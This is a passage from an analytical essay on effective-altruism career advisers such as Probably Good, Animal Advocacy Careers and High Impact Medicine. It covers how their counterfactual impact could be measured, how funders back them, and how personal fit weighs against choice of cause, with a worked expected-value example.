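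Siobhan Ball, a commenter on the assessment, asked how Probably Good separates its own effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Probably Good said it asks people how likely they were to make the change without its help, and also looks at their comments and which of its services they used. It called the method "very much a work in progress". If somebody says there was a 40% chance they would have changed career anyway, an evaluator could count 0.6 of a transition. Probably Good hasn't said whether it applied such a discount to the 85. People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and someone who has just had a helpful conversation may give the adviser too much credit.

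The published figures also don't divide the transitions by cause. A commenter from FarmKind, which raises money for farmed animal charities, wrote that its first hire, who was excellent, had found out about FarmKind through Probably Good. Others may have gone into global health or AI safety. On the 80,000 Hours ranking, 85 moves into AI safety would have a very different value from 85 moves into global health, so a donor who accepts that ranking can't tell from the total how much good Probably Good did.

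The total also can't show whether any of these 85 people would otherwise have gone into AI. With the hundredfold gap of the earlier example, Probably Good would break even if it diverted about one person in a hundred. That is less than one of these 85, so no survey of them could reliably detect it. However, in 2024 Probably Good said that most of its audience found it without already knowing about 80,000 Hours or Animal Advocacy Careers. If that's still true, there are probably fewer people for it to divert.

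### A test nobody seems to have run

The founders wanted to know whether broad advice leads more or fewer people into the priority paths. In the comments on *Introducing Probably Good*, they said they might eventually compare people who discovered 80,000 Hours through Probably Good with people who discovered it some other way. In the short term, they planned to track changes in people's values, beliefs and plans. They expected these measures to be very noisy, so they intended to rely heavily on qualitative evidence and the judgement of experienced advisers.

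The comparison they proposed would be informative but hard to interpret. People who reach 80,000 Hours through Probably Good may have started out less interested in AI. If fewer of them entered priority paths, their initial interests could explain it, regardless of the advice they got. The comparison would also leave out the people a critic would worry about most, those who used Probably Good and never reached 80,000 Hours.

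A commenter suggested a small randomised trial that would avoid these problems. Probably Good would pick applicants who could reasonably go to either adviser, leaving out anyone clearly set on global health or the long-term future. It would advise half of them, chosen at random, and refer the other half to 80,000 Hours, which would agree to speak to them. 80,000 Hours might do the same with some of its own applicants. The organisations would then compare how many people in each group pursued a priority path, whether they stuck with it, and how well they were doing.

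Another commenter liked the idea but doubted that it would produce a clear answer. Career outcomes vary widely between people and are hard to measure objectively, and many of those assigned to Probably Good would look at 80,000 Hours anyway. The two organisations also wanted different results. 80,000 Hours hoped a few people would enter its top careers, while Probably Good hoped for smaller improvements for more people.

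The worry about numbers is justified. Suppose 5% of one group and 10% of the other would enter a priority path. A trial would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That's around 860 suitable applicants, but Probably Good has held only a little over 500 calls, with people of all kinds, since it restarted advising. If 30% of each group consulted both advisers and the difference disappeared for them, the trial would need about twice as many people. Measuring changed plans would take fewer, because people change their plans more often than their jobs, but people don't always carry out their plans.

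Counting how many people enter priority paths would answer the founders' own question directly, so the different goals are less of a problem there. But that count would not be a fair way to judge which adviser does more good overall, because someone who moved from an ineffective health charity to an excellent one would count as a failure. Counting that move properly means deciding how much it's worth compared with a move into AI safety, which no trial can settle.

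The second commenter also suggested that Probably Good could choose whom to advise by lottery, since it would probably have more applicants than it could take. This would be easier to organise because 80,000 Hours wouldn't need to take part. Comparing applicants who got a call with those who didn't would give much better evidence of the calls' counterfactual impact than asking people to guess it. The comparison would be less useful for judging Probably Good's advice against that of 80,000 Hours, but it could still show whether a call makes someone more or less likely to go into AI.

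Probably Good does not appear to have published results from either kind of trial or from the comparison its founders planned. Its May 2026 assessment includes no figure for entry into priority paths.

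## Other advisers on personal fit and choice of cause

### Careers that help animals

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that reduces animal suffering, ran a randomised trial of its advice and later called the trial a mistake. The organisation started in July 2019 with help from Charity Entrepreneurship, which incubates new charities. It soon tested its one-to-one advising and its online course by randomly assigning half the applicants to a control group and waiting six months for the results. The two services seemed equally promising and the course looked like better value, so the organisation paused advising for a year.

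By September 2024, Animal Advocacy Careers thought this conclusion was wrong. It judged that advising had a major influence on 7 of the 26 career changes it contributed to, compared with 5 of 41 for the course. Advising had also led more often to critical positions, such as founder or senior leader. But these later figures have no control group and rely on the organisation's own judgement of how much it influenced each person. Its estimated returns were also fairly close, at 14 to 1 for advising and 12 to 1 for the course. Its experience is a good reason for any trial, including one at Probably Good, to follow people for much longer than six months, but a weaker reason to give up random assignment.

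Animal Advocacy Careers works on one cause and uses personal fit to help people choose among jobs within it. It advises readers to consider both a path's average impact and how well they would do in it, since someone who is very good at a job may achieve several times as much as someone who isn't. It took most of this advice from an article by Todd, so an adviser can evidently share 80,000 Hours' view of fit without sharing its focus on AI.

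Its advice on judging fit is specific to animal advocacy. People who dislike confrontation may do better in research or operations than in campaigning, and people who doubt that shrimp are sentient may struggle to stay motivated in a job helping them. It also suggests listing at least ten options before deciding, including some outside the field.

In its first five years, the organisation filled 105 roles. It estimated that these placements and some donations were worth $2.5 million, on spending of $950,000, or about $2.60 for each dollar spent. That is far below the returns it reports for advising and the course, probably because those figures leave out most of its shared costs. Animal Advocacy Careers (2025) reported that 26 people had moved into animal advocacy roles in 2024, and that it had held more than 100 coaching sessions and was aiming for 240 the next year.

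In an autumn 2026 advert for an operations associate, Animal Advocacy Careers said it had helped more than 400 people into roles they probably wouldn't otherwise have got. The figure was 105 two years earlier, so the organisation must have either grown very quickly or started counting more kinds of role. It had already decided in 2024 to look beyond nonprofit jobs.

### Careers for experienced professionals and doctors

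High Impact Professionals is for mid-career and senior people. It encourages them to think about how they could best use their skills, money and professional networks, whether or not they end up at a nonprofit. Its main service is a six-week programme in which small groups meet weekly to plan their next steps. According to the organisation's *Applications Open for Impact Accelerator Program*, 359 people have completed the programme.

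High Impact Professionals estimated that in 2025 it supported more than 50 career transitions, up from its estimate of 36 for 2024, and brought in about 70 new pledges to give to effective charities. It had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, helped by many volunteers, and valued the results at $2.5 million, or 16.2 times their cost. It removed a few transitions from its earlier totals because they had fallen through, which is a good sign for the remaining ones.

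High Impact Medicine helps medical students and doctors find the best use for their training, but doesn't advise school pupils on whether to study medicine. It chose what it called an "open framing", inviting medics to explore areas such as global health, health policy, biosecurity and mental health. Within about six months it had launched a German branch and was running a fellowship group in Tehran.

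High Impact Medicine wrote a career guide for medics with Probably Good, then found that many people who wanted to help the world were still reluctant to spend time planning their careers, so it set up a career-planning course. Its published results are partly testimonials. In its impact survey, it quoted one participant who had expected to work on the wards as a "typical doctor" before taking its fellowship, and another who now wanted a high-impact career, perhaps in public health. These testimonials describe changes in people's plans, and some of these people may still end up working on the wards.

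### Coefficient Giving's money for careers

Coefficient Giving supports Probably Good, High Impact Medicine and High Impact Professionals through its Effective Giving & Careers Fund. Its *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) argues that traditional careers advice focuses on personal fulfilment and leaves a gap for people who want to do good. It describes Probably Good as increasingly valuable to young professionals interested in global health and animal welfare because 80,000 Hours now focuses on AI. High Impact Professionals fills a different gap, since most similar programmes are for young people. High Impact Medicine directs doctors towards fields where they would do more good.

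Coefficient Giving doesn't treat any of this as a substitute for AI careers, and another of its funds supports organisations that help people into biosecurity and AI safety. Its farm animal welfare programme funds Animal Advocacy Careers, with a grant of $1.5 million listed for 2025 under Coefficient Giving's former name, Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving profiled Keyur Doolabh, who was an emergency doctor in Australia and gave about a third of his income to global health causes. He reckoned he was mostly helping patients see a doctor 20 minutes sooner, since a colleague would have treated them anyway. An adviser at High Impact Medicine steered him away from management consulting and suggested starting a charity. He co-founded Healthy Futures Global, which works on syphilis in pregnancy, and he predicts it will save around 5,500 lives in the Philippines over five years.

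Doolabh estimates that he would have needed 50 years in emergency medicine to have the same impact. If he were taking credit for all 5,500 lives, he would have been saving 110 a year as a doctor and donor, which is hard to believe. He is probably claiming only a small share of the charity's total, which would be sensible because several organisations helped create the charity.

Miri Muntean found Probably Good's guide to nonprofit entrepreneurship in late 2021 and later co-founded a charity that improves access to contraceptives in Nigeria. Ameer Virani moved from responsible tourism to farmed fish welfare after taking the High Impact Professionals programme. Both, like Doolabh, also went through the Charity Entrepreneurship incubator, which the same fund supports. If the adviser and the incubator each counted all the good a charity does, Coefficient Giving would count it twice.

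Simon Ling, a children's doctor, joined the High Impact Professionals programme because someone at 80,000 Hours recommended it. He now runs High Impact Medicine, so 80,000 Hours does sometimes help people find advice and work outside AI.

Coefficient Giving admits that careers work is harder to evaluate than the rest of its portfolio, but it is spending much more on it. *Going Bigger* (2026) says that its fund for careers work and effective giving has nearly three times as much money for 2026 as in earlier years. Within three to five years, the fund hopes the groups it supports will produce more than 1,000 career changes annually. High Impact Professionals and Probably Good together currently report a little over 100 a year. The fund has not resolved how much to value different types of career shift, and the same question makes Probably Good's total of 85 transitions hard to interpret.

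As part of the expansion, the fund invited careers organisations to apply for money. It thought there was a 25% chance of getting more than 40 applications, and it got 474. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announced about $13 million in grants to 28 organisations. The fund had expected to give about $5 million. Thirteen of the grants are "cause-neutral", which here means they support moves into any of its priority areas. The other 15 are closely tied to one or two causes, most often global health and development.

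Most of the money went to fellowships and placements, such as one that puts graduate students into global health institutions to work on vaccines. Many of the strongest applicants came from outside effective altruism, and several were new to the fund. The fund estimates that each dollar will produce about $5,500 of social benefit, though it calls the figure early and uncertain. High Impact Professionals claims a return of 16 to 1, so the two are almost certainly measuring different things.

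### What counts as fit

These advisers all leave room for people to choose work that suits them. A critic could say that this lets people keep the cause they started with and call it personal fit. In *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, Joris (2024) described meeting people at an event who had recently finished an introductory course in effective altruism. Many planned to work on climate change or gender equality, which they had cared about before the course. They had studied the subject and felt motivated, so they concluded that their fit was very good and that this work must be the best thing they could do.

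Joris thought many of them were overestimating their fit, underestimating how much careers differ in impact, or mistaking commitment to one cause for a wish to do the most good. The post recommends finding high-impact options first, then asking which might suit you. A commenter explained that fit is a convenient excuse because people can claim to know their own abilities better than anyone else does, and so can rate their fit as high for careers they already want and low for the others.

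Amber Dawn, another commenter, replied that motivation and roots in a field are a big part of fit, particularly now that many of the usual effective altruist jobs have too many applicants. Someone who cares about climate change but moves into AI safety out of duty has to compete with people who already have expertise and whose interest in AI makes it easier to work hard. David T added that a crowded cause can be a better place to start a career because it has more jobs for graduates without special skills. A good quantitative researcher might make little difference at a charity evaluator that could have hired someone similar, but might transform a charity working on gender equality.

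Lorenzo Buonanno pointed out that people seldom give Joris's warning to someone who chose to study the inner workings of neural networks because they already liked it. That seems fair, since people who enjoy AI research have the same reason to exaggerate their fit.

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours shared Joris's worry. Caring about an issue raises someone's fit for work on it, but she thought it "way too quick" to conclude that they must be a better fit for that work than for work on other issues, because many other things affect fit and every problem offers many different jobs.

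Fit is therefore a stronger reason to stay in a cause when less of someone's advantage would carry over to another. A good fundraiser or manager could probably take most of theirs to a new field, while an expert on malaria drugs would lose a lot. Joris's order, with impact first and fit second, makes most sense for students, who have the least to lose by changing direction.

Competition for jobs is a problem outside AI too. Lauren Mee, a founder of Animal Advocacy Careers, no longer believes that recruiting people into nonprofits is the best way to help animals. She estimated in *Lauren Mee's quick takes* that the person hired makes a really significant difference in fewer than 20 nonprofit roles a year, or perhaps 50. She thinks more people should consider government, food companies, retailers and the media, where they may be the only person in the room who cares about animals.

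A commenter replied that the shortage of good roles varies a great deal. The commenter said that fish and invertebrate welfare still need people, as do lobbying, management and fundraising, and that a nonprofit job is still the best option for some people. If this is right, advice has to depend heavily on the person even within a single cause.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo takes a similar view of careers in AI safety. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) assumes that readers already agree that AGI safety is the "biggest lever" for changing the world, and advises them to choose roles in the field mainly by fit, meaning a combination of what they are really good at and really enjoy. He thinks that for most pairs of jobs in the field, the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one matters far more than any other difference in impact.

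Animal Advocacy Careers uses fit in a similar way, for a different cause. This approach can't help someone choose between the two causes, because each adviser picks a cause before considering fit. Ngo partly answers the worry about competition with the example of a friend who had worked at four leading alignment organisations, in jobs that didn't exist until she suggested them. That is encouraging for people with the confidence and skills to do the same, but probably not for most applicants.

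### An invented example

Some simple arithmetic shows how fit can outweigh cause. The numbers here are invented. Suppose someone is choosing between a job in AI safety and one in global health, and works out the expected value of each by multiplying three things:

expected value = value of the role with a typical hire × the person's performance relative to a typical hire × their chance of getting the role

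| | Value with a typical hire | Relative performance | Chance of getting it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Global health | 20 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 15 |

Suppose an AI role is worth five times as much as a global health role with a typical hire in each, but one candidate would do three times as well in global health and is five times as likely to get that job. Global health is the better choice for this person, because the AI role would have to be worth more than 15 times as much to be better. If it were worth 100 times as much, which is roughly the difference that 80,000 Hours thinks a choice of problem can make, AI would be better by 100 to 15. Advisers who agree completely about someone's fit can therefore still give that person opposite advice if they disagree about how much more one role is worth.

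The calculation leaves out what the person does if they aren't hired. They could try for the AI job first and apply for the global health job if they are rejected. That is worth 5 + 0.9 × 15 = 18.5, more than applying only for global health. But this works only if preparing for the AI job doesn't use up years or spoil their chances in global health.

It also leaves out who would otherwise fill the job. If a typical hire would take the global health role, this person adds only the half by which they outperform that hire, and the expected value falls to 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5. In AI they would replace someone twice as good, so the expected value is 100 × −0.5 × 0.1 = −5. But an employer who can judge applicants wouldn't pick someone half as good as the next candidate, so an offer would be evidence that the person had underrated themselves. If nobody else suitable wanted the job, the original calculation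 would be about right.

Finally, training can improve a person's fit. Suppose two years of training would make this person as good as a typical hire in AI safety and raise their chance of getting a job to 30%. The AI option would then be worth 100 × 1 × 0.3 = 30, twice as much as global health. Whether that justified the two years would depend on what else they could do in that time, how long they stayed in the field afterwards, and whether the work could wait.
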